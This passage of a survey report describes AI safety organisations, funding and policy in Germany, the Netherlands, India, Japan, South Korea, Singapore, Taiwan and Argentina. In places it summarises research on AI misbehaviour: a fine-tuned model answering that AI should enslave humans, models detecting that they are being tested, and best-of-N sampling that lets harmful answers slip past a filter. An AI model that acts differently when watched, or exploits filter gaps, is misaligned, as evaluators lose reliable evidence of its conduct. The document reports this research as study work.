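### Policy work in Berlin

Germany has several organizations that can explain frontier AI to officials, including KIRA, a Berlin think tank on AI risks. Its founder, Daniel Privitera, was a lead writer of the first International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that Yoshua Bengio chairs and many governments support. Maksym Andriushchenko, a researcher in Tübingen, led a chapter of the 2026 edition, according to the Foresight Institute's page on him. Writing for the report is a good way for specialists outside the main English-speaking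 centers to reach governments, because officials who would ignore a small think tank may read a document that their own government helped commission.

The German government now supports frontier safety in principle but has been reluctant to burden industry. It opposed binding rules for foundation models in 2023, and in November 2025 it joined France in asking for a delay to the EU's rules on high-risk systems. It signed the Finnish declaration in September 2026, but two months later neither published list of governments supporting the Paris Call included Germany.

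Germany still seems to have no AI safety institute. The federal cybersecurity agency, the BSI, already works on the security of AI systems, so creating a small team there to test frontier models would be easier than creating a new institution. The team would also give graduates of the Tübingen groups a reason to stay in the country. However, it might study only hacking and neglect loss of control.

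### Campaigning from the Netherlands

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in 2023. It is the parent movement of Pause IA in France. PauseAI held its first protest in May 2023, outside Microsoft's office in Brussels. A year later it organized protests in 13 countries on roughly the same day, though only about 20 people came to the one in London. Anyone can join its online community for free, so the number of members is a poor guide to how many would come to a protest or write to a politician.

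PauseAI's clearest result in a parliament came in Britain. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without publishing a safety report alongside it, which PauseAI argued broke a promise Google had made at the Seoul summit. About 60 people protested outside Google DeepMind's London office in June, and in August 60 British parliamentarians signed the group's open letter to the company. Google faced no penalty, but the campaign shows that a small protest can get politicians' attention when it concerns a specific broken promise, which gives them much more to act on than a general demand to stop AI.

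The Existential Risk Observatory, which Otto Barten founded in Amsterdam in 2021, works mainly through newspaper articles, public debates and policy proposals. It has also tried to measure its effect, which few campaigners do. Its researcher Alexia Georgiadis asked Dutch and American participants to name likely causes of human extinction before and after showing them an article or video about AI. More people named AI afterward. This is encouraging, but some may have named AI because they could easily guess that the researchers expected it.

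The Observatory's surveys also found that the share of Americans who named AI without prompting rose from about 7% to 12% between late 2022 and spring 2023. ChatGPT came out at the start of that period and the news was full of AI, so no single organization can take much credit for the increase. A better experiment would show the material to a random half of the participants and ask everyone again a few months later, including whether they had contacted a politician.

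There is even less evidence of an effect on Dutch policy. The Dutch government signed the Paris Call and joined the European laboratory announced in December 2026, but it had diplomatic and industrial reasons to do both. Campaigners could measure their influence by asking members of parliament to table a particular question or motion and recording how many do. Small turnouts can also hurt a campaign, since an official who sees 20 protesters may conclude that voters don't care.

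### Smaller communities farther east

Poland has produced some of the region's best-known work through collaboration with a research hub abroad. Anna Sztyber-Betley of the Warsaw University of Technology co-authored the 2025 paper on "emergent misalignment", a project led from Berkeley. The team trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws, then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model almost never gave such answers. Projects like this let researchers in Warsaw do important work without waiting for a local institute, although most of the credit and later funding will probably go to the hub.

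Bulgaria started with a research institute, INSAIT, which opened in Sofia in 2022 with ETH Zurich and EPFL as partners. The state promised it about $100 million over ten years. Most of its research is on AI in general, but it worked with ETH and a Swiss company to turn the EU AI Act's broad requirements into concrete tests and run them on 12 language models. INSAIT is also a possible employer for the best students taught by volunteers at AI Safety Bulgaria, which is in the same city.

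Hungary has so far contributed mainly by training people, through courses in Budapest. Researchers in Romania, Latvia and Lithuania seem to have published little on AI safety. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian engineer who helped create Skype, has been one of the largest donors to AI safety for over a decade. But most of his donations have gone to organizations abroad, and Estonia has no safety group as prominent as the one in Prague. Unlike the Bay Area's early donors, he hasn't drawn many organizations to move near him.

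## Using a summit and a large talent pool: India

India has a very large supply of engineers. Its technology industry employs more than six million people, according to government figures in Tech Observer (2025). In February 2026 India also hosted the largest of the global AI summits. A summit brings ministers, donors and company heads to one city for a week, which no local group could arrange alone. But ten months later, there was little sign that the event had created lasting jobs in AI safety.

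### What existed before the summit

The best-known academic group is the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras, an engineering university in Chennai. It opened in 2023 with Google among its funders. Its head, Balaraman Ravindran, chaired the committee that drafted the government's AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025, so the center already had access to officials. Digital India's *IIT Madras and IndiaAI Mission to Host Global Conclave* announced that the center and the government would hold a meeting on safe and trusted AI that December. It is unclear how many of the center's staff work on severe risks.

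Most public money for AI comes through the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year program that the cabinet approved in March 2024. *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), by the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, puts the mission's budget at ₹10,372 crore (a crore is ten million), or about $1.1 billion. The mission's Safe & Trusted AI component gets ₹20.46 crore (about $2.2 million) over the five years, or 0.2% of the total. The mission set aside five times as much for overheads and contingencies.

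In 2024, Indian policy experts debated whether the country needed an AI safety institute. According to Carnegie Endowment (2024), supporters thought one could supply technical skills that the government lacked and keep rich countries from writing all the rules. The government announced the institute in January 2025. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) describes a hub-and-spoke design, in which universities and companies join a central hub and take on projects. This design is cheap and uses existing researchers, but the hub still needs people who can test a new model quickly when it comes out.

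The mission chose eight projects in its first round. In its second, it chose five from more than 400 proposals, according to AI Spectrum India's *India selects five nationwide projects to strengthen safe and trusted AI*, so Indian researchers clearly wanted to do the work. The projects cover subjects such as deepfake detection, bias, privacy and the security of generative AI, but none of the published themes is loss of control. One project, at IIT Jodhpur, studies machine unlearning, which removes unwanted information from a trained model and could in principle remove knowledge useful for making weapons.

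Sources disagree on whether the institute exists yet. SuperKalam's *Safe & Trusted AI Pillar under IndiaAI Mission Strengthens Citizen Trust* (2026), a summary of a July government release, describes it as established. But on October 1 the Hindustan Times published an opinion piece headlined *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026). Six days later Sudeep Shrivastava, the mission's chief operating officer, talked about adding projects after the institute's "formal constitution", according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). In practice the institute seems to be a set of 13 university projects, and nobody seems to have published a staff count.

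India also has several capable policy groups, including Carnegie India, the Observer Research Foundation and the Centre for Communication Governance in Delhi, though most work on AI policy in general. Some foreign policy experts are interested in extreme risk. *India's AI Gambit*, from NatStrat, a think tank led by a former ambassador, cites the call for a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and argues that India can legitimately demand responsible behavior from the leading developers. An organizer who wants to discuss loss of control may find foreign policy experts more receptive than the technology ministry.

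Training has depended more on outside organizations. The nonprofit Impact Academy recruited Indian engineers and scientists for its Global AI Safety Fellowship, which offered up to six months of paid research with established safety organizations, mostly abroad. It is unclear whether the fellowship is still running or how many fellows now have safety jobs in India.

### The week in New Delhi

The AI Impact Summit ran from February 16 to 20, with the themes of people, planet and progress. One of its seven working groups covered safe and trusted AI, and the others covered subjects such as skills, energy use and access to computing power. Estimates of attendance range from 300,000 to 600,000. Singh and colleagues report that companies announced more than $200 billion of investment, mostly in data centers, and that more than 300 exhibitors showed their work.

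The summit's declaration has the broadest support of any in the series. An early copy of the text, AI Impact Summit (2026), lists 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* counts 91 endorsers and FPF's *Taking stock* counts 92, so a few presumably joined later. China and Russia endorsed it, as did the United States and Britain, which had refused to sign the Paris text a year earlier.

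The text was easy to sign. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times and says nothing about loss of control, weapons or testing models before release. The section on security recognizes the importance of voluntary measures led by industry. It also mentions a "Trusted AI Commons", a shared collection of benchmarks and testing tools, which is apparently the working group's "AI Safety Commons" renamed. The American delegation said in New Delhi that it totally rejected global governance of AI, so a stronger text would probably have lost American support.

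The thirteen developers that promised better testing in underrepresented languages, among them Meta and the Indian company Sarvam AI, also agreed in New Delhi to publish anonymized statistics on how people use their models. These statistics could help governments understand AI's effects on jobs. Neither promise deals with severe risks, unlike those that companies made in Seoul in 2024.

### How AI Safety Connect used the week

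AI Safety Connect, which organizes meetings on AI safety alongside large diplomatic events, held its own one-day meeting in New Delhi on February 18. About 250 officials, researchers and company staff came, according to ANI's *AI Safety Connect convenes 250 global leaders in New Delhi* (2026). The program included nine panels and demonstrations of safety tests. Among the speakers were the Dutch prime minister, Dick Schoof, and the head of the EU AI Office, Lucilla Sioli. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon sent people to discuss how industry approaches safety.

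The organizers followed this with a session on industry the next day and a panel for ministers during the main summit on February 20. This is a sensible way for a small organization to use a summit, because most of these people were coming to Delhi anyway and the organizers only had to persuade them to give up a few hours.

The results are hard to judge. ANI's article reads like a press release and mentions no agreement, grant or new post. Schoof urged middle powers to work together, and the Netherlands signed the Paris Call nine months later, but it might well have signed without the meeting. AI Safety Connect could learn more by asking participants six months afterward which new projects or contacts came out of the day.

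### Did India choose the right agenda?

Indian officials argue that access to AI has to come first. Amitabh Kant, a former head of the government's policy think tank, told AI Safety Connect's audience that AI is not fit for purpose if women, farmers and students don't use it. In July a junior foreign minister told a UN meeting that poorer countries had to close gaps in capacity before they could take a meaningful part in AI governance (IANS, *India remains committed to shape safe AI future*, 2026).

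There is a good practical case for this. Less than 20% of the world's population speaks English, as Casovan (2026) points out in *Notes from the AI Governance Center*, and the Indian government used the summit to announce eight models built for Indian languages. India mostly uses models from other countries, so it has little control over how companies train them. That is also a reason to test them, because a dangerous flaw could hurt hundreds of millions of Indians who had no say in the model's release.

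Others think the summit pushed catastrophic risk aside. Cyrus Hodes, a co-founder of AI Safety Connect, complained that the word "safety" kept disappearing from the titles of these conferences and, he feared, from their agendas. The declaration supports his complaint, but the wider program supports it less, since Yoshua Bengio presented the International AI Safety Report and several groups discussed testing. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) calls the event "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference" but notes that these discussions dealt with a serious technical problem: models now reach top scores on existing tests so quickly that the tests stop being informative.

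A third group of critics is more worried about corporate power. A month before the summit, Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues (2026) argued in the AI Now Institute paper *The India AI Impact Summit 2026* that governments in the Global South were advertising their populations to AI companies as a source of customers and data. They cited India's digital payment system as a warning. The state promoted it as open public infrastructure, but Google Pay and Walmart's PhonePe now dominate it. They also objected that each summit had reserved its second day for closed meetings between governments and industry. They are not natural allies of Hodes, because they thought the earlier summits had paid too much attention to future risks from the most advanced systems.

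The investment announcements and the companies' undemanding promises fit this prediction fairly well. It is less clear that industry took over the agenda, because the Indian government, like France with Mistral, had its own reasons for wanting what companies wanted. It wanted data centers and foreign investment, and it had chosen light regulation months before the summit.

The conflict between access and safety is also smaller than it sounds, at least financially. Raising safety's share of the IndiaAI Mission's budget from 0.2% to 1% would cost about $9 million over five years, less than the allowance for overheads, and would not require India to give up any language model or data center.

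### What remained by December 2026

The government halved the IndiaAI Mission's funding for the year starting in April 2026, according to *IT committee flags funding cuts and delays*. ThePrint reports that the parliamentary committee examining the budget also criticized the technology ministry for spending slowly. A safety group that wins a grant from the mission should therefore expect to be paid late.

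The Indian AI Research Organisation, a new independent nonprofit in Gujarat, could become an important employer. The mission and other partners support it. New Kerala's *IAIRO Appoints AvenuesAI's Vishal Mehta as Technical Advisor* (2026) lists its work as frontier research, training and applying AI in areas such as health care and education. Safety isn't on that list, but an organization that plans to do frontier research will need people who can test its models.

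Testing capacity was still small. Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, said in October that India had not produced a single AI safety benchmark. A team led from IIT Bombay had published *IndiBias*, a test of social bias in English and Hindi, in 2024, so his claim is too harsh if bias counts as safety. He may well be right about severe risks. When the international network of safety institutes tested models in Telugu, which tens of millions of Indians speak, India was not among the countries running the tests.

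On February 10, just before the summit, the technology ministry issued the firmest new rules, ordering online platforms to label AI-generated content and take down prohibited content within three hours. India otherwise relies on existing laws and industry regulators, such as the central bank. As Rajagopalan describes it in *India's AI Wedding Buffet*, regulators who already understand an industry govern its use of AI and learn from recorded incidents before writing rules. This approach has much the same weakness as Mistral's idea of regulating products instead of models.

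On October 8 the technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month. It would cover safety and security and give industry a key role, according to Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* (2026). By December 6 the paper was a month late, and the ministry blamed the delay on developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

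The summer's incidents probably did more than the summit to create this interest in rules. Shrivastava cited Anthropic's Mythos model and the attack on Hugging Face when he said India urgently needed proper regulation. He also asked for India to be included in talks on AI safety, after the United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. India had hosted 100 delegations in February but evidently still had no place in those talks.

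Foreign AI companies expanded in India. Anthropic opened an office in Bengaluru in the week of the summit, and OpenAI had announced one in New Delhi the previous August. Both companies had made these plans before the summit, so little of the expansion can be attributed to it. Their programs in India have mainly promoted adoption, such as OpenAI's work with teachers and Anthropic's on agriculture, education and Indian languages. A local organizer may get speakers and model credits from these offices, but probably can't rely on them for safety research jobs. Anthropic's safety fellowship is also closed to people living in India.

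### Millions of engineers, few safety jobs

Nobody seems to have counted the AI safety jobs in India, but the public budget allows a rough estimate. Safe & Trusted AI funding is about $440,000 a year. If a junior researcher costs $11,000 a year, that would pay for 40, with nothing left for supervisors or computing. That is about one researcher for every 150,000 people in the technology industry. Private companies and foreign donors pay for some additional jobs, and many academics work on related subjects, but even ten times as many jobs would be very few for a country with so many engineers.

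More introductory courses would do little about this. A founder in Bengaluru would probably do more good by creating ten jobs for experienced engineers than by teaching another 500 students.

Businesses could pay for some of those jobs. India has more than 1,800 "global capability centres", where foreign companies employ Indian staff for work such as engineering, and over 500 of these centers work on AI. They need people who can check whether an AI agent is safe to connect to a company's systems. This work is closer to ordinary software testing than to alignment research, but it would teach skills that a government institute also needs.

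Regulation would create more of this demand. In Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026), Srinivas Padmanabhuni of the Indian testing company AiEnsured calls for an independent regulator that can demand tests and delay the release of a dangerous model. His company would presumably benefit. Chetan Mangalwedhe, who runs another technology company, would keep rules for models voluntary until an Indian laboratory trains one at frontier scale, but would make rules for uses such as hiring, credit and public services binding now. Even this milder proposal would give companies a reason to hire testers, which the voluntary declaration does not.

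### A test for the next host

A year after a summit, the host can check each announced result by asking who promised it, who is paying for it and what now exists. It should also ask what would have happened anyway. India's year ends in February 2027, so this is an early reading:

| Result | Promised | Who pays | State by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety institute | January 2025 | IndiaAI Mission, from about $440,000 a year | 13 projects; not formally constituted in October |
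| Trusted AI Commons | February 2026 | Not named in the declaration | Unclear |
| Company statistics on AI use | February 2026 | Companies | Anthropic already published some before the summit; others unclear |
| Better testing in underrepresented languages | February 2026 | Companies | Unclear |
| Labels on AI-generated content | February 2026 | Online platforms | In force, but issued before the summit |
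| Consultation paper on AI rules | October 2026 | Technology ministry | Late |

The labeling rules are the only thing India has clearly delivered, and they didn't come out of the summit. The institute is the best candidate for a second. Ten senior researchers at, say, $43,000 each would cost $430,000 a year, or about 0.2% of the IndiaAI Mission's average annual budget. That would use up nearly all the current safety funding, so the government would have to add money or stop funding the projects.

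Switzerland can apply the same test before its summit in June 2027. A host has the most bargaining power while governments and companies still want a place on the program, so it should settle the budget and the permanent posts before the summit starts.

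## Building beside strong states and technology firms: Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Taiwan

Japan's AI safety institute received about $56 million in its latest budget, while the country's independent AI safety groups together pay for the equivalent of two or three full-time jobs. Both figures are estimates from *Case for funding AI safety in Japan*, a 2026 appeal by Koskinen, a volunteer director of AI Safety Tokyo. Unlike India, which has few safety jobs because it spends little on safety, Japan has the money, but it goes to the state and to companies. Independent groups in Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Taiwan all have to find useful work that capable ministries and very large technology firms aren't already doing.

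### Japan's volunteers

AI Safety Tokyo started in January 2023. According to the group's later funding request, its founder paid for the first year personally because of visa problems. The group still meets every month to discuss a paper or policy in English, while the AI Alignment Network (ALIGN) runs events in Japanese. Koskinen counts about 80 AI safety events a year in Japan. Volunteers also do research. Shiba AI Lab has about 35 researchers and almost no budget, but it has presented work at ICML and ICLR, two leading machine learning conferences.

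Hardly any of these people can get paid. Koskinen's contacts submitted 20 to 25 grant applications in 2026, and only tiny ones for venue fees succeeded. Some researchers can't legally or practically accept foreign grants because of visa, tax or banking rules. About a dozen people Koskinen knows came to Japan, did independent safety research for six months and then left the field for lack of money. Some of them had already been trained at the field's expense in programs such as MATS or ARENA.

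Koskinen thinks $2.1 million would raise the number of paid full-time jobs outside the state institute from 2.5 to 44 in 2027. This looks slightly optimistic, because at Koskinen's own figure of $60,000 a year for a mid-career researcher, 41.5 more people would cost about $2.5 million. Each would still cost much less than an entry-level researcher in the US, who costs at least $105,000.

The proposed solution is a Japanese nonprofit that would raise money abroad and pass it on. Twenty people applying separately to five funders would write 100 applications, but if each applied once to the nonprofit and it applied to the five funders, the total would be 25. The nonprofit could also receive foreign money for people who can't receive it themselves.

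The state institute can't easily fill the gap. Koskinen reports that it had 31 staff in April 2026 and that the prime minister had told it to aim for about 200, so it could become a large employer. But it has no grant program, and many of its leaders are still executives at technology companies. Other public money for safety research goes through programs designed for companies and consortia.

### The conference that left Tokyo

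The Technical AI Safety conference (TAIS) was the Japanese community's best-known event. In April 2024 it had 18 talks over two days in Tokyo. The 2025 event lasted an afternoon and had 169 attendees, according to TAIS. In May 2026 the conference moved to Oxford, where it had room for 300 people. The talks there covered whether AI models scheme against their users, how to verify a system's behavior mathematically, and the prospects for cooperation with China.

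Koskinen blames the move on the lack of funded organizations in Tokyo. Oxford probably gave the conference stronger speakers, and anyone could watch online. But students in Tokyo lost the chance to meet researchers in person without flying abroad, and offering that chance is much of the reason to hold a conference outside the hubs.

### What Japanese companies study

Some researchers with company salaries and computers do work that any safety group would value. One example is *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026), which comes largely from LY Corporation, the company that runs the messaging app LINE. The paper examines a common way to get better answers from a language model. The model writes many answers to the same question, a safety filter removes those it flags as harmful, and a second model picks the highest-scoring answer remaining.

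Every filter misses some harmful answers. If the scoring model rates those answers highly, generating more answers makes the system more likely to pick a harmful one. Suppose one answer in 100 is harmful, gets through the filter and outscores every safe answer. With *N* answers, the chance that the system picks a harmful one is 1 − 0.99^*N*, or about 63% for 100 answers and 99% for 500.

The effect was weaker in a test on real but fairly small models, using 714 prompts meant to elicit harmful answers. The system returned a harmful answer 9.1% of the time when the model wrote one answer and 13.4% when it wrote 256. With a different scoring model, the rate fell to 6.8% instead. A developer who measures only the filter's accuracy could miss the problem, so it makes sense to test the filter and the scoring model together.

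Most corporate safety work in Japan probably has more commercial aims. In February 2026 SB Intuitions, a SoftBank company, began a joint project with NICT, a state research institute. NICT (2026) lists the risks as false statements, inappropriate language and copyright infringement, and describes demand for AI that reflects Japanese law and values. A researcher who wants to study loss of control may struggle to get corporate funding.

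### What the Seoul summit left in South Korea

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Samsung and the internet company Naver joined the companies that promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. Naver published its plan within a month and said it would assess its most capable models every three months. The South Korean government opened a state safety institute that November. These steps gave new work to a company and a government body, but there is little sign that independent organizations gained anything comparable.

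KAIST and Seoul National University have strong AI researchers, and Seoul National also has a group that studies AI policy. Student and volunteer groups seem to be small, and none is as well known abroad as AI Safety Tokyo. Korean civil society is more visible on rights. Minbyun, an association of human rights lawyers, and other groups complained that the country's new AI law gives more protection to businesses that use AI than to the people AI affects.

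That law, the AI Basic Act, took effect on January 22, 2026. Companies must label AI-generated content and manage the risks of AI used in areas such as health care, hiring and lending. Extra safety duties apply to some models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any.

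The law therefore creates more work for lawyers and compliance consultants than for alignment researchers. A company won't spend much more than $20,000 to avoid a $20,000 fine, except perhaps to protect its reputation. An independent group could still find customers by testing hiring or lending systems in Korean, and the same staff could later test for more dangerous capabilities.

The most relevant Korean research so far comes from the state institute, which worked with its Singaporean counterpart to test whether AI agents leak sensitive data during ordinary office and customer service work. The Singapore AI Safety Institute reports that across 12 realistic tasks, agents sometimes finished the job correctly but mishandled the data, a failure that a company would miss if it checked only whether the work got done.

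### Singapore's fast-growing hub

The Singapore AI Safety Hub (SASH) opened in early 2025 as a shared workspace and events venue. According to its 2026 job advertisement *Head of Operations*, SASH grew from 1.2 to 10 full-time staff after December 2025 and planned to double that number within months. It was also looking for a permanent office for up to 40 people.

Its first residential fellowship was due to run from September 21 to December 4, 2026. SASH's *The Singapore AI Safety Fellowship applications open* offered 5,000 Singapore dollars a month (nearly $4,000), housing, travel and up to $30,000 of computing per project. The mentors came from institutions including Oxford and two leading Chinese universities, Tsinghua and Fudan, a combination few other fellowships can offer.

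The British foundation Astralis, one of SASH's funders, helped it grow, as did the government's attitude toward AI safety. In *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange* (Teo, 2026), the digital minister says that Singapore can't outspend the largest countries on AI and wants to compete on trust instead. She calls safety "a vital aspect of our value proposition". Her ministry is starting a program to accredit private AI testers, which could bring independent evaluators paying customers.

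Other organizations have followed. FutureCIO (2026) reported in August that FAR.AI, a Californian research organization, had chosen Singapore for its first office outside the US. AI Safety Asia, a nonprofit that works on AI governance across the region, contributed to the 2026 edition of the Singapore Consensus on research priorities.

SASH's best-known research comes from Neo Research, an evaluation group it plans to turn into a separate company. Neo put models in fictional situations that threatened their goals or continued operation, and measured how often they recognized that they were being tested. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports rates of 60% for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, 39% for Zhipu's GLM 5.1 and 17% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The problem is not limited to Chinese models, since the rate for Claude Opus 4.5, an American model, was nearly 80%.

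The researchers attributed DeepSeek's low score to weaker reasoning, so a low score isn't necessarily reassuring. A model that recognizes a test may still behave as it otherwise would. But if it behaves better because it recognizes the test, the results are weak evidence of how it will behave in use.

### How rivals agreed on the Singapore Consensus

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists technical problems that researchers think deserve more work. Eight researchers from universities and institutes in the US, Canada, China and Singapore prepared a draft, drawing on the International AI Safety Report and on existing research agendas from organizations such as OpenAI and Anthropic. They sent it to everyone attending a conference in Singapore on April 26, 2025, which drew more than 100 people from 11 countries. On May 8, after several rounds of comments,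 the organizers published the points that had broad support.

The text has three parts, on assessing risks, developing systems that do what they are meant to do, and controlling them once they are running. The part on risk assessment covers ways to let outsiders test a model without being able to steal it.

The contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as researchers from Tsinghua, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. They could agree partly because the organizers left out policy research, which avoided most of the disputes over who should regulate whom. They also took part as individuals, so their agreement did not commit their employers or governments.

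The main argument for cooperating was that some safety knowledge gives a competitor very little advantage. The text compares this to Boeing and Airbus sharing safety information while competing for the same customers. The argument works well for methods of measuring risk, but less well for research that also makes a model more useful, such as getting it to follow instructions reliably, because a company may want to keep that research to itself.

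A list of priorities is also much easier to agree on than a budget. The 2025 text drew on agendas that many participants had already written, so the agreement shows only modest progress. Later joint projects between American and Chinese researchers would be a better measure. In May 2026, Teo mentioned offers of funding for such research but gave no amount.

That month's follow-up meeting produced a second edition, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including some from Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance. It added a fourth part on societal resilience, or how to limit the damage when prevention fails. According to the 2026 edition, existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. More research won't help much to prevent such incidents unless companies have stronger reasons to use those methods.

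The 2026 edition lists four contributors from SASH and three from Japan and South Korea combined, all three of whom work at the state institutes. Neither edition lists anyone affiliated with a Taiwanese institution.

### Taiwan's small community and its chips

Taiwan seems to have no independent AI safety organization with a substantial paid staff. It does have g0v, a community of volunteer programmers who have built tools for public participation since 2012, and Taiwan has used such tools to consult the public about AI. In March 2024 the digital ministry texted 200,000 people and brought 447 of them together in small online groups to discuss fake advertisements, many of which used AI to imitate celebrities. The participants wanted platforms to verify who was paying for an advertisement, and a law passed that July required platforms to do so.

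This is an unusually clear policy result for a public consultation, though the government already wanted to act on fraud and nearly everyone dislikes scams. An organizer could try the same method on a harder question, such as when a company should have to shut down a model.

Taiwan's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It sets out principles such as safety and accountability, requires ministries to develop detailed rules and contains no penalties for companies. The digital ministry must work out how to classify AI risks. A few people with technical knowledge, even without an organization, could be useful while officials write these rules.

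Taiwan matters to AI mainly for its chips. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's. If governments agree to limit the training of dangerous models, they will need ways to check where such chips are and what they are computing. SASH has built a portable device to demonstrate one such check, on what chips compute when they run a model. Taiwanese engineers would be well placed to judge whether devices like this could work at scale and whether someone could fool them, but there seems to be no local employer that would pay them to do it.

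### Advocacy, careers and neutral ground

| Place | Room for public campaigning | Main money for safety work | Use as neutral ground between the US and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Legally free, but few people know the issue | State and companies | Some, though it is a US ally |
| South Korea | Strong tradition of protest | State and companies | Some, though it is a US ally |
| Singapore | Tight limits on protest | State and foreign philanthropy | High |
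| Taiwan | Active civic groups | Unclear | Almost none |

Singapore has the best conditions for research but the worst for a group like PauseAI. Demonstrations need a police permit except at one designated spot in a park, and foreigners face further restrictions. SASH depends on good relations with the government for its meetings and joint research, so it probably finds it easier to criticize an AI company than Singapore's AI policy.

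In Japan and South Korea, the main obstacle to joining an AI safety organization is often the risk to a person's career. Large firms there still tend to reward long service, so a 40-year-old engineer who leaves one may never find an equivalent job again. Koskinen reports that most successful research grants in Japan have lasted 6 to 12 months, and that some researchers found this too insecure compared with a normal job. SASH shows that experienced people will move for a proper salary. More than 70% of its team had other careers first, and it expected to pay its head of operations at least $125,000.

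A cheaper option for a nonprofit in Tokyo or Seoul would be to borrow staff from companies. Companies already lend staff to Japan's state institute, and a firm might lend a nonprofit an engineer for a year on the same terms. The engineer would have a job to return to, but the nonprofit couldn't credibly let that person evaluate the employer's own models.

A neutral location is useful mainly to organizations that work with both American and Chinese researchers. Singapore has good relations with both countries, and *In Singapore, AI safety was never off the table* (Damazo-Santos, May 2025) described it as a neutral hub for AI safety. Koskinen is otherwise critical of Japan's state institute but thinks the institute has made Japan a credible neutral party too. A group in Taipei has little chance of being accepted as neutral, because Beijing claims Taiwan and objects to its taking part in international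 bodies.

### Do strong states need independent organizations?

A capable state can do much of this work itself. It can hire engineers, get access to companies' models and turn research into rules, while a nonprofit with three employees can do little of that. Singapore's government organized the meeting that produced the Consensus, and officials in Tokyo and Seoul can call the head of almost any domestic technology firm. On this view, a donor would do better to help train civil servants than to pay for another small organization.

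This is largely right about routine testing and technical standards. It is less convincing about findings that a government may not want to publish. Japan's institute answers to the ministry that promotes the AI industry and takes many of its leaders from that industry. According to Koskinen, it hasn't published an evaluation of any frontier model. Neo Research has far less money but has published results on several Chinese frontier models. A government that wants good relations with Beijing might have hesitated to publish those results.

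Each place may therefore need only a few independent groups, provided that they can publish without asking permission and have enough money to last. Singapore comes closest to having such groups, but SASH's managing director already lives mainly in London, where the organization is setting up a British charity. SASH's independence from the Singaporean government also has not yet been seriously tested, for example by a finding that embarrasses a ministry.

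## Building with few permanent institutions: Africa and Latin America

No government in Latin America runs an AI safety institute, and no university there seems to have a permanent group for technical AI safety research. In Africa, only Kenya belongs to the international network of state institutes. Even so, people in several countries have set up courses, scholarships and research projects, mostly with volunteers and small foreign grants. Two of the best-known programs have already closed.

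### From a first course to a first paper in Buenos Aires

The Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub, or BAISH, started in 2024 and is probably the largest AI safety community in Latin America. More than 250 people belong to its WhatsApp group. According to BAISH, its monthly social events draw 50 to 80 people, about half of them new.

Members start with an introductory course, then join a workshop where they recreate recent safety papers in code. After that they can join research sprints or apply for AISAR, a scholarship with a mentor. According to BAISH, AISAR scholars work 20 hours a week for six months and receive $600 a month and a computing budget. The first class, in late 2025, had six scholars, and the second has places for 15.

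A scholar gets $3,600 for about 520 hours of work, less than a fifth of what MATS pays for roughly the same number of hours. But the part-time schedule lets people keep studying or working, so they risk little by trying research.

More than 80 people have taken BAISH's courses. The hub says it has helped 20 members get into outside programs, including eight at ML4Good, and five get full-time jobs in AI safety. Some of those five are its own directors, and the employers it names, such as Apart Research and 80,000 Hours, are all abroad. FAIR, a sister project at the University of Buenos Aires, does research on alignment and on testing AI systems, and could eventually employ some of the graduates.

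Much of the community's research begins at weekend hackathons run by Apart Research. This research includes work on monitoring a model's written reasoning and on making tests for weapons knowledge harder to fool. BAISH also lists *Table Top Agents*, a tool that uses AI to play through policy scenarios.

One paper from this community, *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues, 2025), deals with weaknesses of AI judges, the models developers use to grade other models' answers. A single judge can be biased, and its grades may change when someone rewords the instructions.

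The researchers used several AI judges, each grading a different quality, such as accuracy or clarity, and then had to combine the scores into one number that matched what a person would think of the answer. A plain average does this badly because an answer that gets 9 for clarity and 1 for accuracy averages 5, though most people have no use for a clear explanation that is wrong.

They therefore trained a small model to combine the scores. It learned from many answers that had both the judges' scores and an overall rating. The simpler of two versions fits a separate curve for each judge and adds up the results:

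rating = *b* + *f*₁(*s*₁) + *f*₂(*s*₂) + … + *f*ₙ(*s*ₙ)

Here *s*₁ is the first judge's score, *f*₁ is the curve for that judge, and *b* is a constant. Plotting the curves shows how much each judge matters. But this version adds up each judge's contribution separately, so it can't learn that clarity counts only when the answer is also accurate. The second version, a small neural network, can learn such combinations but is harder to inspect. Both versions predicted the ratings better than a plain average did.

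The main weakness is that the overall ratings came from a language model simulating different kinds of people, so the method may work less well on real people's preferences. Collecting a few hundred ratings from people in Buenos Aires would be a cheap way to test this, but a volunteer group may have nobody with the time to do it.

### Brazilian and Spanish-language groups

Brazil has several small groups. AI Safety Brazil covers everything from biased algorithms to catastrophic risk, which helps it talk to Brazilians who care mainly about present harms. CEGIA focuses on bringing AI safety into policy debates.

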